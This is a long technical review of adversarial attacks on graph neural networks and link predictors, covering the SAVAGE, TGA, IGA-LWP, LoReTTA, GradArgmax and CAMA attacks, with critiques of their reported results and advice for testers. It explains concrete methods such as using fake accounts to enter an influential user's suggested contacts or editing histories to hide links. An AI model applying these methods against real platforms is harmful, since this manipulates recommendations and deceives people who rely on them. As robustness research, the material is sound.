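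With a local measure and a single target link between u and v, the attacker can find the best deletions in linear time. For resource allocation, he cuts off the shared neighbours in order of increasing degree. For Jaccard and similar measures, he should cut off a different shared neighbour with each deletion and leave all other edges alone. Deleting a link from u to a neighbour it doesn't share with v would raise the Jaccard score, because shared neighbours would then make up a larger part of the remaining neighbours.

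The other easy case is a group in which every pair is a target of equal weight. An outsider who knows S members is a common neighbour of S(S − 1)/2 pairs, and deleting one of the outsider's edges to the group lowers the total number of common neighbours, summed over all pairs, by S − 1. If three outsiders know four, three and two members, the total is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. The best first deletion lowers the total by 3 and the next two lower it by 2 each, which leaves 3. Always choosing the deletion with the largest reduction is optimal here, and Zhou and colleagues extend the result to resource allocation. If only some pairs are targets, the reduction also depends on which members an outsider knows, and this method is not always optimal.

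Even in the hard cases, greedy deletion is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible reduction in common-neighbour counts. If the best deletions would bring a total of 10 down to zero, the greedy attack brings it to 3.7 or lower. The same guarantee holds for the Katz index, although finding the optimum is NP-hard even for one link. For the other local measures, the guarantee applies only to an upper bound that the attacker minimises in place of the true total. In tests with 20 target links, on a Facebook network of 786 people and on artificial networks, a fairly small number of deletions lowered the similarities a lot, while random deletions at the target nodes did poorly. The hardness proofs therefore give a defender little protection. *Manipulating Node Similarity Measures in Networks* (2019) also describes kernelisation, which shrinks a hard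 problem before solving it, as useful in practice.

The bigger weakness is the use of a sum of the target links' scores. An attacker could halve the sum by reducing the scores of ten target links to zero and leaving ten others unchanged, and an analyst who checks the highest-scoring pairs would still find the unchanged ten. *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* (2018) instead judges the attack by AUC and average precision, which depend on how the hidden links rank among the other unconnected pairs. The attacker can then lower a link's rank without changing its score, by adding edges that raise the scores of other pairs.

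### A place in a list of recommendations

Some attackers want to move up a ranking. *Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Trappolini, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) describes a social-network user who wants to appear among an influential account's suggested contacts. He does not control that account, but he can follow and unfollow others and create fake accounts. In the directed graph of who follows whom, he wants the model to predict an edge from the influential account, the victim t, to himself, s.

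Their method, SAVAGE, minimises

$$-\ln p(t,s)+\beta\,\lVert\tilde A_s-A_s\rVert_1+\gamma\,\lVert\mathbf v_{\text{new}}\rVert_1$$

The first term falls as the predicted score rises. The second counts the changed edges around the attacker, and the third counts the fake accounts in use. The attacker sets β and γ, which weight these two counts and replace the fixed budget. Raising the score from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the first term by 0.41, so using ten more fake accounts to do it reduces the total only if γ is below 0.041, even before counting their edges. An attacker with a fixed budget of accounts has no such reason to leave any unused.

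SAVAGE is a white-box attack that gives each possible edit a value between −1 and 1 and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. It then adds edges with values of at least 0.5 and deletes those with values of −0.5 or less. Trappolini and colleagues choose attackers and victims more than two steps apart, so that the edits leave the victim's vector unchanged in a two-layer GNN. The attacker can therefore raise the score only by changing their own vector.

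The table compares SAVAGE with a version without penalties and with an adaptation of IGA. Each entry gives the success rate and the average number of fake nodes.

| Network | SAVAGE | No penalties | Adapted IGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 75%, 58 | 95%, 95 | 60%, 100 |
| GPlus | 80%, 36 | 93%, 47 | 23%, 50 |
| Citation2 | 85%, 13 | 85%, 38 | 90%, 50 |
| Arxiv | 80%, 36 | 95%, 45 | 70%, 50 |
| Cora | 83%, 48 | 83%, 60 | 80%, 80 |
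| Wikipedia votes | 100%, 14 | 100%, 30 | 40%, 50 |
| Synthetic | 100%, 14 | 100%, 29 | 90%, 50 |

The penalties cut the number of fake nodes by between a fifth and two thirds, and on four of the seven networks they did not lower the success rate. Random edits succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time. But SAVAGE also changed the degree distribution more than the adapted IGA did, so it needs fewer fake nodes partly because it rewires more heavily.

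These figures need some caution. Trappolini and colleagues say they attacked 20 pairs in each network, which would make every success rate a multiple of 5 per cent, but the reported rates include 83, 93 and 23 per cent. The adapted IGA also has the same results on Citation2 and the synthetic graph for all four reported measures, which looks like a copying error.

A more basic problem is that a score above 0.6, which counts as "success" here, doesn't guarantee a place in the list. If a model gives 100 accounts scores above 0.6 and the site suggests ten, 90 of them don't appear. The attacker needs to beat the tenth-highest score among the victim's candidates. A tester can use that score as the threshold, or record the attacker's rank before and after the attack.

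The transfer results have a similar gap. After SAVAGE's edits, the attacked pairs' average common-neighbour score was 70 times as high as before, their Jaccard score 93 times and their resource allocation score 2.9 times. Trappolini and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers to these predictors. But the attacker needs a place in the other predictor's list, and these increases may not be enough to get one. The pairs started far apart, so their original scores were probably tiny. If they had 0.1 shared neighbours on average, a 70-fold increase would give them seven, and the accounts already at the top of the list may have fifty.

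### Changing a predicted weight

Link weight prediction estimates a number, such as how many messages two students exchange, so the attacker has no class boundary to cross. Pu and colleagues' attack, IGA-LWP, therefore replaces the classification loss with the squared error on the target link, (w − w′)², where w is the true weight and w′ the prediction. The attacker changes only the weights of existing links. At each step he picks the link with the largest gradient, as in IGA, but raises or lowers its weight instead of adding or removing the link.

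This loss behaves differently from cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the weight of a link between i and j is

$$2\,(w'-w)\,\frac{\partial w'}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

so it vanishes when the prediction is exactly right. An attacker who doesn't know the true weight can't substitute the model's original prediction, as he often can in classification, because the first gradient would be zero everywhere.

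The factor w′ − w also makes the attack push each prediction further in the direction of its existing error. Suppose a strong tie has a true weight of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model predicts 0.92. The attack will push the prediction up, where the error can't exceed 0.10, although pushing it down could produce an error of nearly 0.90. Someone who wants to hide a strong tie should minimise w′ directly. A tester should try both directions and keep the larger error.

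Pu and colleagues attacked a graph auto-encoder with attention, SEA, on four networks. They hid 10 per cent of the links, drew ten targets from these, and averaged over ten runs. The budget for each target was half the sum of the degrees of its two end nodes. The global attack can change the weight of any link, while the local attack can change only the weights of links at one end of the target. Errors are root mean squared errors.

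| Network | Nodes, links | Error before | Error, global attack | Error, local attack | Correlation with true weights, before and after global attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-net | 296, 2,137 | 0.190 | 0.321 | 0.301 | 0.42, −0.12 |
| *C. elegans* (metabolism) | 453, 2,025 | 0.100 | 0.210 | 0.184 | 0.66, −0.14 |
| NetScience | 575, 1,028 | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| UC-net | 1,899, 13,828 | 0.187 | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.52, −0.22 |

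The errors are measured on a rescaled weight, e^(−1/w), which turns 2 into 0.61 and 10 into 0.90, so an error of 0.3 is like mistaking ten messages for two. The negative correlations probably follow from the loss. Predictors tend to overestimate weak links and underestimate strong ones, and if the attack enlarges these errors, the predicted order can reverse.

The local attack did almost as well as the global one, whereas restricting IGA to one end of the target cut its success by more than half. SEA's design may explain much of this difference. Its prediction uses only the weights of links that touch a neighbour of either end of the target, so even a global attacker has to change nearby links. This would also explain why random changes across the whole Neural-net graph raised the error only from 0.1896 to 0.1904. On NetScience the local attack did slightly better than the global one, so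 the greedy global search must have missed some useful changes.

The budget is again generous for a local attacker. Half the summed degrees of the two end nodes is their average number of links, so he can change nearly all the links at one end. Counting changed weights also doesn't limit how much each one changes, so a tester should set and report a limit on the size of the changes too. When Pu and colleagues ran DeepWalk, node2vec and a GCN on the altered graphs, IGA-LWP raised the models' errors more than random changes did, and more than changes to links whose ends share many neighbours.

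### Which parts of the past can change

An attacker who targets the prediction of future links must also decide when each edit takes place. One common approach to prediction divides the history into snapshots, each containing the contacts from one period, and predicts the next snapshot from the last few. The attacker then chooses a pair of nodes and a snapshot for every flip.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced TGA, which they call the first attack on dynamic network link prediction, in *Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction*. The victim model, DDNE, predicts a person's next contacts from that person's contacts in earlier snapshots of the network. To hide a future link between i and j, TGA computes the gradient of the link's predicted probability with respect to each of i's possible past links, and selects the five with the largest gradients in each snapshot.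 It flips each of these in turn, adding the link if it is absent or removing it if it is present, then runs the model again and keeps the flip that lowers the probability most. It repeats this up to ten times. In the Enron email network, with 2,628 addresses and two past snapshots, one person has 5,254 possible flips, of which TGA tests ten per round.

The table gives the share of links that this greedy version hid, with the average number of edits in brackets. A failed attack counts as ten edits. Each figure comes from the 100 links that rank highest on the property in the column heading. Betweenness measures how many shortest paths run through a link.

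| Email network | Predicted probability | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADOSLAW (a manufacturer) | 100% (2.7) | 99% (1.7) | 100% (1.5) |
| DNC (US Democratic Party) | 93% (5.4) | 90% (4.5) | 95% (4.3) |
| LKML (Linux developers) | 73% (5.7) | 38% (7.8) | 77% (3.8) |
| Enron | 83% (4.2) | 86% (6.0) | 98% (2.2) |

A simpler attack, which flips the pair with the largest gradient in any snapshot without checking the result, hid 54 per cent of the most probable DNC links, compared with TGA's 93 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to TGA's use of temporal information. But the simpler attack also uses the gradients for all the snapshots. Only TGA checks the effect of each flip, and this could account for much of the gain.

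The ban on editing the target link also needs rethinking for future links. If i and j emailed each other last month, that contact is only evidence about next month's link, so deleting it doesn't change the correct prediction. TGA's algorithm allows such deletions. They may be the easiest way to hide a regular contact, so a tester should report results with and without them.

An attacker who controls the archive can change any snapshot, but an ordinary participant can only add contacts from now on, because he can't delete emails from other people's records or backdate new ones. When TGA could only add links, its success on the most probable Enron links fell from 83 to 69 per cent, and on the best-connected ones from 86 to 20 per cent. On RADOSLAW it still hid all the most probable links, but needed an average of 5.0 edits instead of 2.7.

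Chen and colleagues also tested TGA on five months of Ethereum transactions among 2,866 addresses and hid 81 per cent of the targets. They suggest that a user could make transfers to chosen addresses to conceal an important later transaction. But a blockchain is built to stop anyone from deleting or backdating a transaction, and TGA's normal version does both. A fair test of this idea would allow only additions to the latest snapshot, or additions in successive snapshots if the user plans months ahead.

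TGA's success against DDNE mostly fell as the number of historical snapshots rose from two to four, because the same ten edits had to outweigh more evidence. Chen and colleagues also claim that predictions further ahead are more vulnerable, but their figures for three successive future snapshots show no consistent trend.

In *Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020) let the attacker change 2 per cent of the edges in each of the most recent snapshots, so the budget grows with the number of snapshots attacked. By default, these are all ten snapshots that the model takes as input. The attacker sees only the model's predictions. The attack is global because it aims to cause as many wrong link predictions as possible in the next snapshot. At each step, a learned policy deletes an edge between two well-connected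 nodes and adds one between two poorly connected nodes, which keeps the number of edges constant. The policy's reward is the drop in F1, a score that combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links that the model finds.

The victim, DyGCN, runs a GCN on each snapshot and passes the results to a recurrent network. The first set of random edits in the table could fall anywhere in the graph, and the second used only the well-connected and poorly connected nodes that the attack used.

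| Data | No attack | Random, anywhere | Random, same nodes | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haggle (contacts between people) | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.832 |
| Hypertext (conference contacts) | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.536 | 0.465 |
| Trapping (voles caught in the same traps) | 0.650 | 0.551 | 0.502 | 0.354 |

On Trapping, random edits among the same nodes caused half as much damage as the learned attack. An average snapshot has about 150 edges, so 2 per cent is three edits. A model that loses this much to three random edits per snapshot is fragile even without an adversary. The learned policy made more difference on the other two datasets. Each result averages only five test sequences, which overlap heavily because consecutive sequences share nine of their ten snapshots.

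### Recent attacks on continuous-time models

Newer predictors often read a stream of events, each with two nodes and an exact time, instead of snapshots. The 2025 attacks on these models edit the history before training. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a surrogate on the clean training history. The attack chooses nodes that are gaining contacts quickly or that connect different communities, then deletes edges that the surrogate scores as likely and adds unlikely ones. Across five datasets and four victim models, the largest drop in mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 35.55 per cent. MRR is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct partner, so it is 1 if that partner always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

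*LoReTTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) uses no surrogate model and assumes that the attacker sees only the training data, which is the first 70 per cent of events. The attacker scores each edge with a simple measure of importance, such as the degrees of its endpoints, and removes the highest-scoring edges. Each is replaced with a false edge between two nodes that have never interacted, at a plausible time close to when both were active. The replacements roughly preserve each node's degree. Across four datasets and four models, the attack lowered MRR by 29.47 per cent on average, and in most cases it beat T-SPEAR, a 2024 attack that uses a surrogate and only adds edges.

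That average comes from a very high perturbation rate of 0.3. The formal budget counts removed and inserted edges together, so at most 30 per cent of the edges should change. But the procedure removes that many edges and then inserts a replacement for each, which doubles the number of changes. If Pal and colleagues followed this procedure in their experiments, their attack made about twice as many edits as one that only adds edges at the same rate. Anyone repeating the comparison should count the edits in the final graphs.

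Pal and colleagues also report that the attack withstands four defences. On the Wikipedia dataset, the clean MRR was 80.5 out of 100, and models with the defence T-shield scored only about 10 after the attack. Without a defence, the attack lowered MRR on Wikipedia by at most 31.5 per cent, which would leave about 55. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the defence, or from how it interacts with the attack. The comparison uses the same clean score for every defence, so it doesn't show how well a defended model performs on clean data.

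## Attacking a graph classifier with gradients

A white-box attacker can search a whole graph at once by computing a gradient for every pair of nodes and flipping the edges between the pairs with the largest values. The effect ranges from almost nothing to a loss of nearly 60 points of accuracy. The usual explanation for the weak results, that pooling causes them, is not well supported.

### The gradient for one edge

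Suppose a model adds up messages for K rounds and then adds up the node vectors. In round k, node v computes

$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(Vx_v+W\sum_u A_{uv}\,h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

where V and W are learned weights. The pooled vector g is the sum of all the final node vectors, and a last layer turns it into class scores. The GNN that Dai and colleagues attacked, structure2vec, uses an update of this form.

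To find the effect of one edge on the loss L, the attacker works backwards from the label. Let s_v^(k) be the derivative of L with respect to the expression inside σ at node v in round k. In the last round,

$$s_v^{(K)}=\sigma'_v\odot\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}$$

where σ′_v is the slope of σ at that node and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Every node receives the same vector ∂L/∂g from the pooling step. The values for earlier rounds follow by passing these derivatives back along the edges. The gradient for the pair i, j is then

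$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(s_i^{(k)}\cdot Wh_j^{(k-1)}+s_j^{(k)}\cdot Wh_i^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

Each term multiplies the message that one node would send by the sensitivity of the loss to what the other node receives. The formula is the same whether or not the edge exists.

Other kinds of pooling change only the first backward step. Mean pooling divides ∂L/∂g by the number of nodes, n. Max pooling passes each entry of ∂L/∂g only to the node with the highest value in that position. A GCN needs extra terms in the last formula, because a new edge also changes the degrees that determine the message weights.

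Dai and colleagues call their greedy rule GradArgmax. At each step it uses the pair with the largest absolute gradient, and the sign decides between adding and deleting. To avoid impossible edits, an implementation can rank the pairs by

$$(1-2A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

which is the predicted rise in the loss if the attacker flips that pair.

### Counting connected components

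Dai and colleagues tested the rule on 15,000 random graphs, 5,000 each with one, two and three connected components. The model had to predict the number of components. Each attacker could flip one edge, according to Wan and colleagues, who repeated part of the experiment. The true number of components is easy to compute, so Dai and colleagues could reject any flip that changed it.

The table shows the accuracy of models with five rounds of message passing.

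| Nodes per graph | No attack | One random flip | GradArgmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 99.07% | 97.67% | 97.67% |
| 40–50 | 97.93% | 85.73% | 75.47% |
| 90–100 | 98.20% | 82.80% | 68.07% |

On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, GradArgmax lowered accuracy by 22 points, but a single random flip lowered it by 12. On the smallest graphs, the gradient gave no advantage. With four rounds instead of five, GradArgmax did slightly worse on those graphs than a random flip, leaving accuracy at 95.80 per cent compared with 95.13. With three rounds, however, it lowered accuracy to between 64 and 67 per cent at every graph size.

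These results look poor next to the single-edge test on Cora, where GradArgmax came within 0.6 points of exhaustive search. But on the graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, a genetic search using the model's confidence scores lowered accuracy to 42.48 per cent, so GradArgmax missed many successful flips.

### Does pooling hide the best flips?

Dai and colleagues suggest that pooling may be responsible. Pooling sends the gradient back to every node, and they argue that this makes most entries of the edge gradient look similar. They add that the gradient in the node attack is "no longer averaged", so useful changes are easier to distinguish.

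Averaging alone cannot cause the problem, because dividing every gradient by n leaves their order and signs unchanged, and GradArgmax uses only those. But pooling can make flips look alike in another way, as the three-node example from the first section shows. In that example, nodes 1 and 2 share an edge, node 3 has no edges, and their features are 1, 1 and −2.

| Edge added | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Mean |
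|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 | −0.07 | 0.91 | −0.59 | 0.08 |
| 2–3 | 0.91 | −0.07 | −0.59 | 0.08 |

Edge 1–3 lowers node 1's output by 1.07 and edge 2–3 lowers it by 0.09, so an attacker trying to lower that output would much prefer edge 1–3. For the graph's output, the two edges have identical gradients, but they also have the same true effect, so the attacker loses nothing by picking either one.

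Similar gradients weaken the attack only when the flips' true effects differ and the gradient's errors are large enough to hide the difference. Suppose the predicted gains for two flips are 0.50 and 0.48. If the errors are around 0.01, the attacker will usually pick the better flip, but if they are around 0.10, the choice is close to random.

Mean pooling shrinks the errors along with the gradients, so it doesn't make this worse. In the example, the slope predicts that adding edge 1–3 will raise the sum of the outputs by 0.79, but the actual rise is 0.24. For the mean, the predicted rise is 0.26 and the actual rise is 0.08. Both predictions are 3.3 times the actual rise.

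The exact effect of adding an edge is the average gradient as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1, but GradArgmax uses only the gradient at 0. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) plots the gradient over this range for four candidate edges. The value that earlier attacks used was too high for three edges and too low for the fourth.

In Dai and colleagues' experiment with five rounds, the attack got stronger as graphs got larger. One would expect the opposite if pooling drowned out the useful differences, because the model pools more nodes in larger graphs. Part of this trend reflects more robust models on the small graphs, where the genetic search lowered accuracy by only 13.2 points, compared with 37.1 on the largest graphs. But GradArgmax's effect grew more, from 1.4 points to 30.1.

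The node and graph experiments also differ in ways unrelated to pooling. A graph of 40 to 50 nodes has 780 to 1,225 pairs to rank, far more than the few nearby deletions the attacker had to rank on Cora. Wan and colleagues also note that every node in the random graphs has the same feature, unlike the papers in Cora, which have different words. The gradient for a pair therefore depends only on the edges around its two nodes. Since many pairs have similar surroundings, I expect many of them to have nearly equal gradients with or without pooling.

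A tester can check how well the gradients rank flips for a particular model without much computation. For a few dozen graphs of this size, the tester can try each flip on its own, record the true change in loss, and compare the resulting ranking with the gradient ranking. If the two disagree, the tester can use the gradient to shortlist perhaps 50 flips and run the model on each.

### Results on real graphs

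The earlier comparison of Wan and colleagues' gradient attack with random search covered only a GCN on two collections. The table shows all six results, with a budget of 3 per cent of the number of nodes squared.

| Model | Collection | No attack | Random search | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | IMDB-M | 50.53% | 47.43% | 39.31% |
| GCN | PROTEINS | 71.73% | 19.46% | 50.60% |
| GCN | COLLAB | 79.73% | 67.00% | 36.67% |
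| GIN | IMDB-M | 48.85% | 40.44% | 37.56% |
| GIN | PROTEINS | 70.53% | 23.21% | 11.90% |
| GIN | COLLAB | 80.80% | 73.01% | 54.00% |

The gradient attack did badly in only one case, the GCN on PROTEINS. In every other case it beat random search and either beat GRABNEL or came within 1.3 points of it. These results don't fit a general claim that gradients fail on graph classifiers.

The results also don't support the idea that gradient attacks fail because pooling spreads the gradient over all the nodes. The GIN used sum pooling, which does spread the gradient this way, yet the attack lowered its accuracy on PROTEINS to 11.90 per cent. The GCN used max pooling, which sends each entry of the gradient to a single node.

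Max pooling causes a different problem because, in each position of the node vectors, only the node with the highest value gets a gradient. Suppose the highest value in one position is 5.0 and the next is 4.9. A flip that raises the second value by 0.5 would raise the pooled value to 5.4, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. Still, the same GCN design was highly vulnerable on COLLAB, so max pooling can't be the whole explanation.

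Sparse graphs may also contribute to the failure. A GCN's gradient weights a new message by the nodes' degrees before the flip, which overestimates the weight by 20 per cent if both nodes have four edges but by only 1.5 per cent if both have 66. The average degree is 3.7 in PROTEINS, 10 in IMDB-M and 66 in COLLAB, and a GIN doesn't weight messages by degree. The GCN on PROTEINS is therefore the only one of the six cases that combines sparse graphs with degree weighting. This explanation fits the results, but it is a conjecture, and a 20 per cent error seems too small to explain the whole failure.

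Wan and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the fact that gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while the attack adds or removes whole edges. They also cite the difficulty of estimating gradients accurately for so many possible edges. But backpropagation calculates these gradients exactly, apart from rounding, and the attack worked well on COLLAB, whose graphs have several times as many node pairs.

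### CAMA: finding the important nodes first

*Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* introduced CAMA, which looks for important nodes before choosing edges. It borrows class activation mapping, a method for showing which parts of an image led a classifier to its answer. If a model uses sum pooling and a single final layer, the score for class c is

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_v w_c\cdot h_v$$

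where h_v is node v's final vector, and w_c and b_c are the last layer's weights and bias for that class. Each node's contribution to the score is therefore w_c·h_v. CAMA sets negative contributions to zero and ranks the nodes for each class. It also makes one overall ranking from each node's best position in any class. A variant called CAMA-Grad uses gradients in place of the final layer's weights and averages the results over all the layers.

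The basic version goes down a ranking of nodes and flips edges between each new node and the nodes above it. It adds an edge only if the two nodes' vectors are different enough and deletes one only if they are very similar. If the prediction doesn't change, it tries the next ranking.

CAMA-subgraph is slower and usually much stronger:

1. Keep the top half of the nodes in the ranking for the predicted class. This leaves about a quarter of the pairs.
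2. Give each remaining pair a value between 0 and 1 that represents a partial flip.
3. Adjust all the values together by gradient descent, using a loss that combines the classification margin with a penalty for values far from 0 and 1.
4. After each round, flip the highest-valued pairs within the budget and run the model on the result. Stop when the prediction changes or after 30 rounds.

The budget was 10 per cent of each graph's edges, rounded up, which allows two flips in an average MUTAG molecule and eight in an average PROTEINS graph. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a GCN with sum pooling lost. PR-BCD, originally an attack on large graphs, also optimises partial flips by gradient descent, one random block of node pairs at a time.

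| Collection | No attack | Random | GradArgmax | PR-BCD | CAMA | CAMA-subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 83.0% | −4.8 | −8.0 | −17.5 | −11.1 | −25.4 |
| PROTEINS | 78.2% | −1.0 | −1.9 | −4.9 | −3.2 | −6.9 |
| NCI1 | 79.0% | −9.5 | −10.9 | −47.8 | −20.7 | −61.4 |
| COX2 | 88.9% | −6.4 | −17.2 | −55.2 | −22.5 | −57.9 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 73.7% | −0.8 | −4.3 | −5.9 | −2.1 | −7.8 |

On NCI1, a collection of molecules, GradArgmax barely beat random flips, while PR-BCD lowered accuracy by 47.8 points. Both attacks use gradients that pass through the same pooling step, so the gradients must contain useful information, much of which GradArgmax wastes when it turns them into flips. I think this is the best evidence against the pooling explanation.

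PR-BCD uses no class activation maps, yet it beat basic CAMA on all five collections in the table. The paper's claim that CAMA and CAMA-subgraph beat the other attacks "in all situations" is therefore wrong. CAMA-subgraph did beat PR-BCD on all five, but it runs the model after every round and stops at the first success. On MUTAG, one run took 34.2 seconds, compared with 0.34 seconds for GradArgmax. A fair comparison would let every attack check the same number of altered graphs.

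Some evidence suggests that the ranking itself helps. On MUTAG, CAMA-subgraph did more damage as the share of nodes it kept fell from 100 to 60 per cent. But searching fewer nodes might be easier whichever nodes are kept, so the experiment needs a control that keeps a random 60 per cent. A node's contribution to the score also differs from the effect of editing its edges, since an atom may contribute a lot because of its type, whatever its bonds.

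CAMA's developers criticise GradArgmax for placing its flips around a single node, as it did in a MUTAG example. The gradient formula explains this tendency, because if a node has a large vector, every pair that includes it tends to have a large gradient. Such flips may be easier to notice, but they aren't necessarily less effective. Wan and colleagues found that successful flips often share an end node.

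### How reliable are CAMA's results?

The developers also computed flips on the GCN and applied them to other models to test transfer. CAMA-subgraph's flips lowered a GIN's accuracy by 59.5 points on MUTAG and 25.8 on NCI1. GradArgmax's flips lowered it by 12.8 and 8.9 points, less than random flips did (16.4 and 11.0).

The transfer results for basic CAMA are doubtful. Of the 12 reported figures, 11 match the white-box results to two decimal places, even though the flips supposedly came from a different model. That looks like a copying error. The figures for CAMA-subgraph don't have this problem.

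Transfer almost disappeared on NCI-H23, a collection of 40,353 molecules. CAMA-subgraph lowered the GCN's own accuracy by 14.4 points, but the same flips lowered the other three models' accuracy by at most 0.52 points. All four models had a clean accuracy of about 95 per cent. Perhaps they mostly predicted one very common class, which would make their predictions hard to change without being evidence that they had learned any more about the molecules.

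CAMA can also change node features. In these tests, it shifted a tenth of the features by 0.1 at a tenth of the nodes. On NCI1 this lowered the GCN's accuracy by 33.6 points, compared with 16.1 when the attacker chose the nodes at random. But NCI1's features mark each node's type with a single 1 among 0s, so features shifted by 0.1 don't correspond to any possible atom.

A later comparison found more mixed results. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) proposes a defence and tests it against three of these attacks. The table shows the accuracy of an undefended two-layer GCN with mean pooling, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

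| Collection | GradArgmax | PR-BCD | CAMA-subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 54.4% | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 62.8% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 38.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 40.2% | 51.8% | 51.5% |
| COLLAB | 59.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |

CAMA-subgraph was the strongest attack only on MUTAG. PR-BCD was strongest on three datasets, and GradArgmax, the simplest of the three attacks, was strongest by 11 points on REDDIT-BINARY. According to the paper, pooling also affects how well attacks work, and just adding a linear layer to the model can weaken them. A tester should therefore run more than one gradient attack on the exact architecture that will be deployed.

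More computing time may not make up for a poor choice of attack. In tests on node classifiers, Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran PR-BCD with more steps and with larger blocks of up to 4 million pairs, but it did not noticeably improve. Their evolutionary search kept improving as they added candidates and rounds.

### Attacking the choice of nodes in hierarchical pooling

Some graph classifiers, such as Graph U-Net, shrink the graph in stages by keeping only the highest-scoring nodes. The gradient does not capture the effect of a flip that changes which nodes are kept.

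Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by attacking the scores instead of the final prediction. They train a surrogate with one message-passing layer and one pooling layer, which keeps half the nodes. Its scores are

$$S=\hat A^2XW\theta$$

where θ is a learned vector that turns each node's vector into a single number. The attack tries to lower the scores of the nodes that the surrogate keeps, in the hope that it will keep the wrong ones. It starts with the highest-scoring node, finds the pair at that node with the largest gradient, adds or deletes the edge according to the sign, and moves on to the next node. If the edit is impossible, it takes the pair with the next largest gradient.

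This surrogate has the same linear form as Nettack's, so an attacker could use Zügner and colleagues' update to compute the exact change in each score without gradients. Tang and colleagues don't make use of this, but it would probably be an improvement, because their gradient formula treats the degrees as fixed. In the three-node example with a feature of 0.6 at node 3, treating the degrees as fixed would give a slope of +0.42 for node 1's output instead of the correct +0.05.

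The attack also ignores the class label and the scores of the discarded nodes. If the kept nodes have scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and the discarded nodes have 0.4 and 0.2, lowering both top scores by 0.2 doesn't change the selection. The prediction may still change, because the surrogate multiplies each kept vector by a function of its score. To check whether the attack works as intended, a tester should count how many kept nodes drop out of the selection.

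Tang and colleagues edited edges at 5 per cent of the nodes and tested the altered graphs on two other hierarchical models, SAG and HGP-SL. As a baseline, they attacked 5 per cent of the nodes at random.

| Collection | SAG, no attack | SAG, random | SAG, attack | HGP-SL, no attack | HGP-SL, random | HGP-SL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 76.0% | 64.4% | 55.4% | 80.0% | 66.1% | 57.1% |
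| Mutagenicity | 76.3% | 66.4% | 43.3% | 81.6% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| ER_MD | 70.6% | 60.0% | 47.8% | 78.3% | 62.2% | 50.0% |
| DHFR | 72.7% | 68.1% | 63.6% | 75.3% | 68.1% | 63.6% |
| AIDS | 95.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 98.5% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| BZR | 87.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% |

The attack usually did at least about twice as much damage as random edits. We can learn little from BZR because its test set has only about 40 graphs, so the 2.5-point drop for SAG is a single graph. On the surrogate, accuracy fell from 76.8 to 49.6 per cent on DD, a collection of proteins, and from 82.5 to 75.0 per cent on BZR. Tang and colleagues describe the DD result as a reduction of 35.49 per cent, which is relative to the original accuracy and equals a drop of 27.3 percentage points.

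HGP-SL lost more points than SAG on five of the six collections, even though the surrogate uses SAG's scoring method and HGP-SL scores nodes differently. The attack apparently doesn't depend on matching the victim's scoring method closely. However, the experiment lacks a test on a model without hierarchical pooling, which would show whether the altered scores matter at all.

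## Attacking a graph classifier through queries

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still send altered graphs to the model and use its outputs to decide what to try next. Class probabilities show whether flipping an edge has brought the model closer to an error, but if the model returns only labels, the attacker can't tell which failed attempts came closer. In the hardest case, the attacker can practise on other graphs but can't query the model on the target graph.

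### Genetic search with class probabilities

The genetic search of Dai and colleagues keeps a population of 100 altered copies of the graph and scores each by the victim's loss, calculated from the probabilities the victim returns. It then breeds new copies from the best ones for ten rounds. Crossover keeps the edges that two copies share and adds a random selection of the edges that only one of them has. Mutation moves one end of a flipped pair, so a flip of u–v might become a flip of u–w.

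In the connected-components experiment, the attacker may flip only one edge, so crossover is almost useless. If one candidate adds the edge a–b and another adds c–d, their offspring either has both edges, which exceeds the budget, or repeats a parent or the original graph. New candidates therefore come almost entirely from mutation. Ten rounds of 100 candidates take about 1,000 queries, but a graph with 15 to 20 nodes has only 105 to 190 possible flips. Trying every flip once would take fewer queries and would always find a successful one if it exists. The genetic search saves queries only on the largest graphs, which have 4,005 to 4,950 possible flips.

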